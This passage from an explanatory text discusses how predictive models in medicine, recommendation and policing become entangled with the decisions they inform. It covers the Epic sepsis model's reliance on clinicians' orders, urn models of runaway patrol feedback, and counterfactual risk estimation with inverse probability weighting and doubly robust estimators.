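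An order also indicates a different level of risk once staff respond to the model. Suppose the warnings make staff more cautious, and they start ordering cultures for half of the patients who look well. The patients are the same as before, but the risk among those with an order is now 47%, while the model still predicts 60%. If staff order tests because a score is high, those orders raise the score further.

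*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) describes how this could happen with one patient. A doctor orders a test because she suspects a dangerous condition, the result is normal, and she rules the condition out. The model still reports a high risk because she ordered the test. She may then investigate further than she normally would, and the new records stop resembling the model's training records.

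### Choosing what to leave out

The most direct method is to check whether a decision produced each input. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call an item clinician-initiated if it exists because of a clinician's choice, such as a prescription, a diagnosis, a referral or a test that isn't routine for that kind of patient. Routine orders and direct measurements of the body don't count. A single test can produce both kinds of input, because ordering it may be a choice while its result reflects the patient's body.

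The decision to order a test can carry more information than its result. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues cite a finding that patients with a normal white blood cell count taken at an unusual hour are, on average, less likely to survive three years than patients with an abnormal count. Clinicians usually order a blood test in the middle of the night because they are worried about the patient.

This makes it hard to remove the decision and keep the measurement. If a developer deletes the order but leaves the result, the model can still infer the decision from whether the result is blank. The developer can restrict the inputs to measurements that everybody gets on a fixed schedule, but then loses the more specific tests. Some routine measurements also reflect earlier treatment. For example, a blood pressure reading taken after a patient has received fluids partly reflects the decision to give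 them.

A developer can exclude both the treatment and the suspicion that prompted it by ending each patient's record just before the first relevant action. This may leave little data to predict from. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that a patient's record typically held 22 laboratory and medication orders when staff first placed an order suggesting they suspected sepsis, and 79 by the time the patient met the formal criteria for it. Someone also has to decide which action counts as the first relevant one, and a worried nurse may have done several things before anyone orders a culture.

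A causal graph can settle some borderline cases. Adarsh Subbaswamy, Peter Schulam and Suchi Saria describe a method in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (2019). The developer first draws a graph of the inputs and target. For every quantity whose causes may work differently after deployment, the developer adds an extra point to represent the change and draws an arrow from it to that quantity. A set of inputs is stable if holding those inputs fixed leaves no open path from an extra point to the target.

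For the blood culture, the extra point is the staff's ordering habits, and the path runs

$$\text{habits}\rightarrow\text{culture order}\leftarrow\text{illness}\rightarrow\text{deterioration}.$$

Two arrows meet at the order, so using it as an input opens the path, and the developer should drop it. Antibiotics are harder because they also affect the outcome, which adds a path from habits through antibiotics to deterioration. Leaving antibiotics out keeps this path open. Including them closes it but opens the path through the illness, unless the record captures everything about the illness that influenced the decision. When no choice of inputs is stable, developers can use the method of Subbaswamy and colleagues to change the target to a counterfactual one, predicting what would happen if somebody set the treatment by hand.

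The graph has to come from people who know the hospital, and the method protects only against the changes they thought to mark.

### Keeping an input for training only

In search and recommendation systems, it is often better to keep an input that records earlier decisions during training, then hold it constant when the model is used. The standard example is an item's position on the screen. People click on the top item partly because it is at the top. A model trained without position overestimates that item's appeal and ranks it first again, which brings it more clicks.

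Suppose any video gets three times as many clicks in the top slot as in the bottom one. One video was shown at the top and 9% of viewers clicked on it, while another was shown at the bottom and got 4%. The first would have got only 3% in the bottom slot, so the second is the better video. *Rules of Machine Learning*, a Google guide by Martin Zinkevich, recommends training the model with position as an input, so that it can learn how much the slot contributes, and then giving every item the same default position when the system is running. The system has to do something like this anyway, because it scores the items before it decides their order. The guide also recommends keeping position separate from the other inputs, ideally by having the model add a function of position to a function of everything else.

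Zhao and colleagues used this design for YouTube in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019). A small side network calculates a correction from a video's position, and the system adds it to the main network's score during training. When recommending videos, the system treats the position as missing. The researchers reported a small gain in viewer engagement in live tests.

This works only if similar items have appeared in different slots. If one type of video is always at the top, the model can't separate the appeal of the video from the advantage of the slot. (Developers can also correct for position by giving clicks different weights, which is a form of off-policy estimation.)

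The same method would fail with the blood culture. If the hospital trained its model with the order as an input and then set it to "not ordered" for every patient, the model would predict 20% for all of them, although 40% of untreated patients deteriorate. In the training data, a missing order meant that staff had looked at the patient and seen nothing worrying. Staff chose whom to test based on something they saw and never recorded, whereas an earlier ranking system chose a video's slot largely from information that is still on file.

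### How much of a prediction comes from decisions

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well a model can predict from recorded decisions with almost no information about the patient's body. They used 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals between 2013 and 2018. Their fullest model received demographic details, information about the provider, and the itemised charges from the first day of the stay. The charges for one heart attack patient include a chest X-ray, aspirin, heparin and two tests for troponin, a sign of heart damage, but not the results. The researchers compared this model's AUROC with the best published results for models that had the full medical record, including notes, vital signs and laboratory values.

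| Outcome | Demographic, provider and billing data | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The two columns come from different patients, so the comparison is rough. The full-record models were tuned to two hospitals and used a full 24 hours of data. The billing data stopped at the end of the calendar day, so a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. contributed only half an hour. The charges might therefore carry even more information than the table shows. But the billing model also had patients' demographic details, and Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues found that demographic and provider details alone captured most of the signal. Some of the charges were also for routine care. For both reasons, only part of the 0.89 for deaths comes from clinicians' judgment.

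The study shows that decisions carry a lot of signal, but it can't show how much accuracy a model would lose without them. A model with only the measurements might get close to 0.95 if orders and measurements largely duplicate each other, but it might do far worse if they don't. Measuring the loss would require training the same model on the same patients with and without the inputs that record decisions.

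Whether the loss matters depends again on the user. Orders are good evidence for the bed planner, but a clinician already knows what she ordered. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that she could still benefit from a model built on decisions if it ran alongside one built on measurements or images. If her actions imply a low risk of a blood clot in the lungs but an imaging model predicts a high risk from the scan, either the prediction is wrong or she has missed something, so the case is worth a second look.

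### The Epic sepsis model

The best-studied example of the problem is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a US company that sells medical record software. The first version, from 2018, was a logistic regression whose inputs included antibiotics. Kamran and colleagues evaluated it on 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, in which 4.9% of patients developed sepsis. They used each patient's highest score up to a cutoff time and repeated the evaluation with different cutoffs.

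The AUROC was 0.87 when the researchers used every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they used only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when they also excluded scores from after the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood in severe illness). In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the criteria. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suggested in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's data encoded clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, perhaps unintentionally.

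The fall could instead occur because any model has less data early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues divided the sepsis patients into five groups by how many orders their records held when staff first acted. In every group, the model did worse before treatment than before patients met the sepsis criteria, but the gap was smaller where the records held more orders. The lack of data probably explains part of the fall, and the model's reliance on orders explains another part.

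They also compared Epic's model with a simple model they built using only vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and information from past visits, with no orders. This is the closest these studies come to testing the removal of orders. Using predictions up to the time patients met the sepsis criteria, the simple model scored 0.60 and Epic's scored 0.62. Using only predictions before the first order, the simple model scored 0.51 and Epic's scored 0.47. A hospital that switched to the simple model would have lost very little but would still have had no early warning. The two models were built separately and differ in more than their inputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing orders. Nursing scores and past visits can also reflect staff judgment, so the simple model was not entirely free of earlier decisions.

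Epic released a second version in 2022, but it isn't clear whether the company removed antibiotics from the inputs. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that corporate documents described a reduced reliance on antibiotic orders, which falls short of removal. Epic's statement in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* mentions a new definition of sepsis but not antibiotics. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) lists medication administration and procedures among the second version's inputs, so the model still uses records of decisions, whether or not those include antibiotics.

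The second version performed better than the first in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which examined 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 between systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. With only the scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Unlike the first version in Michigan, it could apparently identify many patients before staff showed signs of suspecting sepsis. It also raised many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

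One can't attribute this improvement to a change of inputs, because Epic also replaced the regression with a large set of decision trees, each health system tuned the model to its own patients, and Epic adopted the international Sepsis-3 definition, which Wong and colleagues used to score both versions. The second version was also sending alerts to staff during the study, while the first ran silently. If an alert led staff to order cultures and antibiotics, it could have helped create the sepsis diagnosis that then counted as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the results, but note that the rate of sepsis stayed at its historical level and that staff at all four systems had already been getting alerts from the first version.

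In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) remove two of these complications by running the second version silently and without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. The AUROC was 0.86, so the model can score in that range without alerts that affect the diagnosis. But they calculated this figure from the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. When they instead tested at each hour whether the score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

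Dutta and colleagues also ran the second version silently on 198,494 encounters in another Massachusetts hospital network, after training it on local data. They report an AUROC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3, with no decline when they excluded scores from after an order for a culture or for intravenous antibiotics. But this extra cut-off removed almost no scores for sepsis patients, because the study already used the time of the culture or the antibiotics as the time of Sepsis-3 onset. A lactate order doesn't set the onset time, and when they excluded scores from after the first one, the AUROC fell to 0.75.

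They conclude that performance didn't decline significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result. The missing information may not fully explain the lower figure. A separate measure of precision rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same cut-off, which suggests that sepsis was more common among the patients who remained and that the comparison was therefore no longer between the same groups.

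### The decision that remains in the target

A sepsis model without inputs that record staff decisions would still learn from those decisions, because they are part of the label. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis as organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection, and they counted an infection as suspected only if staff cultured a body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient with sepsis whom nobody tested or treated therefore counts as healthy, and flagging him counts as a false alarm.

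An alert can also lead staff to create the label that makes it look correct. Suppose 100 patients have failing organs for reasons other than infection. Without alerts, staff would give 20 of them cultures and antibiotics as a precaution. With alerts, they do so for 50. The number of patients wrongly labeled as having sepsis rises from 20 to 50, and the model appears to have predicted these cases.

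A model can depend on clinicians' decisions even if its inputs are purely physiological. *Machine Learning Models for Analysis of Vital Signs Dynamics* presents a model that uses just three commonly monitored measurements to predict the onset of sepsis four hours before the attending physician decides to start antibiotics. The physician's decision still determines when the predicted event happens, so developers need a different label to remove that dependence.

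Even if staff can't influence a label through their paperwork, a feedback loop can remain when treatment changes the outcome itself. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues distinguish diagnosis from prognosis because the illness a patient has generally doesn't depend on what the doctor believes or does, while a prognosis assumes a particular standard of care. Removing an input doesn't change that assumption. Predictions for the original ward oscillated even though there was no input that recorded decisions.

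## Choosing outcomes that the decision does not reach

The original ward's predictions oscillated because treatment changed the outcome the model was predicting. The hospital could avoid this by predicting something that treatment doesn't change. Developers can collect the label through a channel that the decision doesn't control, measure the outcome before the action can take effect, or train only on data from before deployment. Any of these can make the predictions stable, but the model may no longer predict what the user wanted to know.

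### Crimes that patrols find and crimes that residents report

Many police departments use past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, and then send patrols there. Some records come from residents, who can call the police from anywhere. Others come from officers who notice a crime on patrol, which they can do only in the places they visit. The forecast therefore affects which crimes officers notice, and the records of those crimes become training data for the next model.

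*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses the difference with a simple mathematical model. One officer polices two areas, A and B. An urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B, in proportion to the crimes on record. Each day, the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the department adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is both the department's estimate of A's share of crime and the share of days the officer will spend there. The aim is for it to match A's true share of crime.

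The model is generous to the police, because it assumes that an officer in an area discovers crime at the true rate. Suppose the daily chance of finding a crime is 10% in A and 11% in B, so A's true share is 10/21, or 47.6%. If the officer starts by dividing her time equally, 47.6% of new records come from A, which is correct. But these records reduce the time she spends in A, and once that has fallen to 47.6%, only 45.2% of new records come from there. In general, if she spends a share $x$ of her days in A, and the crime rates are $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, the fraction of new records that come from A is

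$$\frac{x\lambda_A}{x\lambda_A+(1-x)\lambda_B}.$$

This is always below $x$ when B has more crime, so A's share keeps falling, and in the limit B gets every patrol. The share falls slowly when the rates are this close. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, A would still get about 30% of the patrols after the officer had recorded a million crimes in B.

If the two areas have the same crime rate, the officer's time settles at a random split, with odds that depend on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. She could end up spending 90% of her days in one of two identical areas and recording nine times as much crime there as in the other.

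Ensign and colleagues also simulated the urn with figures on drug crime in Oakland, California, from an earlier study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. Police had recorded 609 incidents in one region and 7 in another, but estimates of drug use implied 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. The first region should therefore have received 61% of the patrols, but in the simulation it ended up with all of them. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every round, to imitate commercial systems that give less weight to old records. Removing old balls speeds up the runaway because they slow changes in each region's share.

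Adding residents' reports slows the loop but doesn't remove it. Suppose that residents also report crime at the true rate, and that the department gives discovered crimes a weight $w_d$ and reports a weight $w_r$, which add up to 1. If $s$ is A's true share of crime and B has the higher rate, A's share of patrols settles at

$$x^*=\frac{1+\kappa}{2}-\sqrt{\left(\frac{1+\kappa}{2}\right)^2-s\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{w_r(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)}{w_d(\lambda_B-\lambda_A)}.$$

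$\kappa$ is the total weight of the reports divided by the weighted difference in discovered crime. With rates of 10% in A and 30% in B, and equal weights, it is $0.5\times0.4$ divided by $0.5\times0.2$, or 2. A's true share is 25%, but its share of patrols settles at $1.5-\sqrt{2.25-0.5}$, or about 17.7%. Other weights give the following results.

| Weight on reports | Share of patrols in A |
|---|---|
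| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 17.7% |
| 90% | 24.0% |
| 100% | 25% |

Only the last row is correct. With reports alone, the officer's location no longer affects the data, so the loop disappears.

### Filtering the discovered crimes

A department that wants to keep using discovered crimes can filter them. In the correction that Ensign and colleagues propose, the department draws a second ball whenever the officer discovers a crime, and records the crime only if the two balls have different colours. If she spends 90% of her days in A, this drops 90% of the crimes she discovers there and 10% of those she discovers in B. The chance that a given day adds a red ball is now $x\lambda_A(1-x)$, and the chance that it adds a black one is $(1-x)\lambda_B x$. The factor $x(1-x)$ appears in both, so new balls arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates. With rates of 10% and 11%, A's share settles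 at 47.6% instead of zero. (Inverse probability weighting applies the same idea by keeping every crime and counting it less where patrols are frequent.)

Reports don't need this filter, so when the data include both reports and discovered crimes, Ensign and colleagues apply it only to the discovered crimes and adjust the weights on the reports.

The filter discards a lot of data. If a department splits its patrols 90 to 10 between two areas with equal crime rates, the filter keeps 18% of the discovered crimes, and at 99 to 1 it keeps about 2%. The filter also needs some randomness in where patrols go. A department that always sent the officer to the area with the higher forecast would have no discovered crimes from the other area for the filter to keep.

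The remaining assumptions, which concern what the records measure, are that officers are equally good at discovering crime in both areas and that their presence doesn't change how much crime there is. Ensign and colleagues call the assumption that discovered and reported crimes track true crime one of their most crucial, and warn that their solutions might not work without it.

They also tested the filter on PredPol, a commercial system that treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes, with each one temporarily raising the expected rate of further crimes in the area. They ran 300 one-year simulations using the Oakland data. Without the filter, PredPol's allocations varied wildly between runs and didn't settle on the correct shares. With it, the allocations still fluctuated, but around the correct shares. A department can apply the filter to the data it feeds into a system without knowing how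 the system works.

### Reports measure willingness to report

Using only reports is simpler than filtering, and some vendors say they do roughly this. PredPol has said that it uses neither arrests nor drug offences, and the makers of HunchLab, another such system, have said that their crime data come from victims' reports. Using only reports limits the forecasts to crimes that somebody reports, which excludes much of the drug crime in the Oakland example.

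A more serious objection is that the number of reports depends on people's willingness to call the police as well as on crime. In the earlier example, the crime rate is 10% in A and 30% in B. If residents report 60% of crimes in A but only 20% in B, both areas produce reports at a rate of 6%. The department then divides its patrols equally, so A gets 50% of them instead of 25%. This error is larger than the one the loop caused with equal weights and accurate reporting, and it never corrects itself.

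In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) used a 2014 survey of roughly 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, to simulate how much this could matter in a real city. Across districts, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims of crime in the previous six months, and 13% to 33% of victims had reported it. They generated six years of artificial crimes that matched the districts' victimisation rates, with each crime temporarily making others nearby more likely. They then removed crimes at random until the share left in each district matched its reporting rate.

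They trained one model on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones, using about four years of data for each. Every day for 189 days, each model picked the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest predicted crime, about 5.7% of the city. They repeated the whole exercise 50 times. Patrols had no effect in the simulation, so any distortion came from reporting alone.

The model with access to all crimes picked about the right number of squares in every district, while the model trained on reports picked too few in some districts and too many in others. Usaquén has the highest victimisation rate in the city, at 18%, and the lowest reporting rate, at 13%, and the model trained on reports picked on average only 20.4% of the true number of hot spots there. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims report, it picked 126.1%. The minimum amount of crime a square needed before the model selected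 it was on average 2.7 times as high in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims report, as in Kennedy. A much simpler model that averaged recent crime counts in each square produced similar distortions, so the problem comes mainly from the data.

Dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate only partly fixes this. When Akpinar and colleagues did so, using the exact rates from their simulation, the number of hot spots in most districts moved closer to the truth, but the hot spots were often placed in the wrong squares within a district. This is because the correction scales every square in a district by the same factor, regardless of where the unreported crimes happened. A full correction would need a reporting rate for each square, and therefore a separate survey in hundreds of small areas. Real surveys also usually record where victims live, which may not be where the crime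 occurred.

A department also cannot easily guess which areas report less crime. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, and Akpinar and colleagues found no clear relation between a district's wealth and its reporting rate. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing areas with similar crime records to look for inconsistencies. It cautions that finding an inconsistency is not the same as estimating how much crime is missing from the records.

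### Whether patrols change the reports

Predicting reports breaks the loop only if patrols don't affect reports, and patrols could affect them by preventing crime. *Police presence, rapid response rates, and crime prevention* estimates this effect from the locations of patrol cars in Dallas throughout 2009. Officers often leave their assigned area to answer a call elsewhere, which reduces police presence in the assigned area for reasons that have little to do with crime there. A 10% decrease in presence led to a 7% increase in crime.

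If patrols deter crime this much, reports will fall wherever a forecast sends officers. A model retrained on those reports will move the patrols elsewhere, and the crime may return. This is the same as the ward's original problem, with patrols in place of treatment. Akpinar and colleagues also point out that a department could withdraw officers from a neighbourhood precisely because they were succeeding there.

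Patrols may also change how willing people are to report crime. Akpinar and colleagues hypothesise this but hold reporting rates fixed in their simulation. Some research they cite suggests that contact with the police can discourage reporting. People whom officers had approached were less likely to report later crimes, especially if they were Black or poor. In Milwaukee, residents of Black neighbourhoods became far less likely to report crime after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man. If patrols instead build trust or make it easier to talk to an officer, they could increase reports, which would attract more patrols.

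The two effects can cancel out in the number of reports. Suppose extra patrols reduce crime in an area by 7% but raise the share of crimes that residents report from 40% to 43%. The number of reports barely changes, and a department that relied on reports would conclude that the patrols had achieved nothing. Ensign and colleagues' result for reports assumes that neither effect exists. Using reports removes the loop that arises because officers discover crime only where they go, which is probably the strongest loop for drug offences, but it doesn't account for deterrence.

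### Outcomes that come too soon for the action to matter

Even when an action affects the outcome, the effect usually takes time. Developers can limit the prediction to the period before the action could make a difference. Suppose the ward's treatment takes six hours to work, and 4% of patients deteriorate before then. A model that predicts deterioration within six hours will give 4% whether staff treat or not, and retraining won't change the figure.

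*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) applied this reasoning to the pandemic. Thirteen teams forecast weekly cases and deaths between October and December 2020. The main evaluation covered forecasts one and two weeks ahead (in practice, 5 and 12 days) because new public health measures were unlikely to have much effect that soon. Boeken and colleagues mention this approach as an alternative to conditional forecasts, since it needs only one number and no list of possible responses.

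Outcomes that respond slowly to decisions can safely be forecast further ahead. Deaths follow infections by several weeks, so researchers considered it reasonable to forecast deaths up to four weeks ahead without knowing future policy. They had used the same limit for cases during the summer, when measures were mostly constant. In the autumn, governments began changing the rules more often, and it became clear that case forecasts more than two weeks ahead depended too much on future decisions. The organisers then stopped showing the longer forecasts by default on their website, though they continued to collect them.

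A short horizon doesn't guarantee accuracy. For German cases one week ahead, the median of the teams' forecasts had an average error of 11,534, against 18,475 for a forecast that repeated the previous week's figure. Two weeks ahead, the median's error was 37,620, worse than the 32,690 from repeating the previous figure. Deaths were easier to predict. Two weeks ahead, the combined forecast for Germany was off by an average of 334 deaths, against 835 for repeating the last figure.

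Much of the trouble with forecasting German cases came in early November, when cases levelled off and most forecasts were too high. Bracher and colleagues think that a partial lockdown and a new testing regime were probably responsible. Many of the models didn't account for such measures and adjusted only once the trend appeared in the data. With a short horizon, decisions made after the forecast don't affect the outcome, but earlier decisions still can. A forecast that combined people's judgments adapted faster than most models, perhaps because its contributors could consider the new measures before they showed up in the case numbers.

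Testing is a special problem because it changes the recorded outcome almost at once. In September 2020, a person in Poland needed four symptoms to get a test, and from late October one was enough. A government that changed its testing rules in response to a forecast could change next week's case count even if the number of infections stayed the same. Developers who choose a short horizon therefore have to consider how quickly a decision can affect the records as well as people's health.

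The method's main limitation is that it can't help with the decision it excludes. A government considering a lockdown needs to know what will happen in a month with and without one, but a forecast for next week is about the same in both cases. The ward has the same problem, because all the treatment's benefit comes after the first six hours. The six-hour forecast might help staff decide whom to watch that evening, or help a hospital prepare for the coming week, but it doesn't help them decide whom to treat.

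### Training only on data from before deployment

A developer can also keep the same outcome and exclude from training any data that the model could have affected. In the ward, this works well at first. The original model learned from records that predate the treatment, so it predicts 40%. If the hospital never retrains it, staff keep treating patients and the oscillation never begins. This prediction is also the patient's risk without treatment, which the clinician needs to know.

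Freezing the data works in this example because nobody had used the treatment when the hospital collected the data. Suppose doctors had already been treating half of these patients, chosen at random. The old records would then show that 25% deteriorate, and a model trained on them would predict a 25% risk. Staff who treat only patients with a predicted risk above 30% would stop treating anyone. As a result, 40% would deteriorate, but the frozen model would still predict 25%. Freezing the data removes the new model's influence but keeps the influence of the earlier treatment policy. Ordinary retraining would at least have revealed that the prediction was too low.

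Frozen data also become outdated. If better nursing lowered the ward's untreated risk, the frozen model would still predict 40%, and the hospital would need fresh data from an untreated group to notice the change.

Data go out of date at very different rates in different applications. New variants made many of the American pandemic scenarios out of date within months. Even a week's delay can matter. In the German forecasts, the combined forecast's error for cases more than tripled when it predicted two weeks ahead instead of one, which amounts to predicting the same week from data seven days older. But a frozen model still receives current inputs, and only the relationships it has learned become outdated. It could therefore lose accuracy much more slowly than these forecasts did, and a developer would have to measure the rate for each application.

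Some indirect evidence suggests that older data slow a feedback loop. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded crimes from Baltimore over 300 simulated days. Officers were more likely to detect a crime when more of them were in the neighbourhood, and in half of the eight settings residents also reported 40% of crimes. The researchers compared PredPol with two versions of a simple density map, one using the last month of records and the other using a much longer history, which still contained many records from before the simulation began.

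In six of the eight settings, the inequality of patrols between neighbourhoods changed most slowly with the long-history map. This fits the urn model, in which forgetting old records speeds up the runaway feedback. On the first day, patrols guided by PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in half of the settings, but by the last day patrols guided by the long-history map detected the largest share in six. The long-history map also had the largest average gap in patrols between Black and White neighbourhoods in six settings, so a slower loop didn't mean a fairer allocation. None of the methods was completely frozen, and the simulation can't show how a frozen method's performance would have changed over several years.

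### Stable predictions of the wrong thing

Removing the decision's influence from a target also removes a warning sign. The original ward's oscillating predictions would raise suspicion. A police department that trains on reports may get the same allocation every year, even though one of its areas has three times as much crime per patrol as another. Its forecasts of future reports could be excellent, and repeated retraining would not reveal the problem.

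Checking whether a substitute outcome is a good one requires measuring the outcome that matters in another way. The Bogotá survey did this for crime by asking people whether they had been victims, including those who never went to the police. For the ward, the hospital could check its old records of untreated patients to see whether those who deteriorated within six hours resemble those who deteriorated later. The two groups may differ. The half of the patients who look worse at the bedside have three times the untreated risk of the other half, but both halves could have the same 4% risk in the first six hours. A perfectly stable six-hour forecast would then give both halves the same risk, even if the hospital began recording how ill patients looked.

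## Predicting the outcome under one fixed action

A hospital can also keep deterioration as the outcome and remove the treatment decision from the target by fixing it at no treatment. The model then predicts the untreated risk, $P(Y^0=1\mid X)$, instead of the factual risk. The two targets can be written as the averages $E[Y^0\mid X]$ and $E[Y\mid X]$, which also cover outcomes other than yes or no.

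The developer has to state which action is the baseline, and it can be something other than doing nothing. For a lender predicting the chance of default, the baseline is approving the loan, since an applicant without a loan can't default.

### Why the untreated patients mislead

Suppose the ward's staff start recording which patients look worse at the bedside, labeling them frail and the others robust. As before, frail patients have a 60% risk if untreated and 15% if treated, while robust patients have a 20% risk if untreated and 5% if treated. Before any model exists, staff treat 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the robust ones. For 1,000 patients, half of them frail, the records show the following.

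| Group | Patients | Number who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| Frail, treated | 400 | 60 |
| Frail, untreated | 100 | 60 |
| Robust, treated | 100 | 5 |
| Robust, untreated | 400 | 80 |

If staff had treated nobody, 300 frail patients and 100 robust ones would have deteriorated, so the true untreated risk is 40%. With the treatment staff actually gave, 205 patients deteriorate, so an ordinary model without frailty as an input predicts 20.5%. Training only on the 500 untreated patients, of whom 140 deteriorate, raises the prediction to 28%, which is still too low.

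The 28% is too low because only a fifth of the untreated patients are frail, compared with half of the ward. It is also below the 30% threshold, so staff would stop treating anyone, and the share who deteriorate would rise from 20.5% to 40%.

Inverse probability weighting corrects the mix. Staff left one in five frail patients untreated, so each of those patients counts as five. They left four in five robust patients untreated, so each of those counts as 1.25. The weighted number of events is

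$$\frac{60}{0.2}+\frac{80}{0.8}=300+100=400,$$

or 40% of the 1,000 patients.

### What has to be true

The calculation depends on three assumptions. Consistency means that the recorded outcome of an untreated patient is the $Y^0$ in the target. The assumption of no unrecorded common causes means that among patients with the same $X$, the treatment decision carries no further information about $Y^0$. Overlap means that every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated. Together they give

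$$E[Y^0\mid X]=E[Y^0\mid X,A=0]=E[Y\mid X,A=0].$$

The first step holds because, once $X$ is fixed, the untreated patients are typical of everyone with that $X$. The second uses consistency to replace $Y^0$ with the recorded outcome. Overlap ensures that there are untreated patients to average over. In the ward, if $X$ includes frailty, the equation is correct and the untreated records give 60% and 20%. If $X$ leaves out frailty, the first step fails and the result is 28%.

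Consistency can fail when one label covers several treatments. If nurses checked some untreated patients every hour, the estimate for "untreated" partly reflects that close monitoring and won't apply to patients whom nobody monitors. van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, add that people may behave differently if they know that no treatment is available.

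A failure of overlap is easier to detect, but software may not report it. If staff had treated every frail patient, a regression could still estimate the risk for frail patients without treatment by extending the pattern it found among robust patients, but the estimate would depend entirely on the shape of the fitted curve.

The assumption of no unrecorded common causes is the hardest to defend, because no one can confirm it from the records. Of the 500 untreated patients, 140 deteriorated. Without treatment, anywhere from none to all of the 500 treated patients might have deteriorated, so the records alone put the risk if no one were treated between 14% and 64%. If treatment never causes deterioration, the 65 treated patients who deteriorated would have done so anyway, and the lower limit rises to 20.5%. Narrowing that range to 40% requires assuming that frailty was the only thing staff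 considered that also affects the outcome, and only the staff can say whether that is plausible.

Adding every available feature to $X$ isn't necessarily safe either. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, warn that some predictors can create a false association between treatment and outcome, such as a variable that two arrows point to in a causal graph. Someone who knows the subject still has to choose the features.

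### Regression, weighting and a combination

The most direct estimator is a regression fitted only to untreated patients, with every feature that influenced treatment among its inputs. It needs a good model of how the outcome depends on those features. Weighting instead needs a good model of the propensity, because it divides by the estimated chance that staff would leave each patient untreated. For the related task of measuring a model's accuracy, Boyer and colleagues suggest weighting when the outcome is very rare or when more is known about how people assign treatment, and regression when the process behind the outcome is well understood.

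A doubly robust estimator uses both models. Let $\hat m(X)$ be the regression's prediction of the untreated risk and $\hat e(X)$ the estimated chance of going untreated. The estimator gives each patient the value

$$\hat m(X)+\frac{\mathbb{1}\{A=0\}}{\hat e(X)}\bigl(Y-\hat m(X)\bigr),$$

where $\mathbb{1}\{A=0\}$ is 1 for untreated patients and 0 for treated ones. Treated patients keep the regression's prediction. For untreated patients, the formula adds the regression's error, weighted to represent similar patients whom staff treated. The developer then averages these values or fits the final model to them.

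Suppose the regression leaves out frailty and predicts 28% for everyone, while the propensities are correct. The predictions add up to 280 events. The untreated frail had 60 events where the regression predicted 28, and the 32 extra events count as 160 after division by 0.2. The untreated robust had 80 events where it predicted 112, and the shortfall of 32 counts as 40 after division by 0.8. The total is $280+160-40=400$, which is correct. The table compares the estimators when one or both models leave out frailty. A propensity model that leaves it out gives everyone a 50% chance of going untreated.

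| Model that ignores frailty | Regression | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Outcome model | 28% | 40% | 40% |
| Propensity model | 40% | 28% | 40% |
| Both | 28% | 28% | 28% |

A doubly robust estimator gives no protection against a common cause that nobody recorded, because both models then lack it.

Both models are usually somewhat wrong. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova prove in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (2020) that the extra squared error from the two models is at most proportional to the product of their squared errors, if developers fit the stages on separate samples and the final regression is stable. If each model is typically off by 10 percentage points, the squared errors are 0.01 and their product is 0.0001, which corresponds to an error of about one percentage point.

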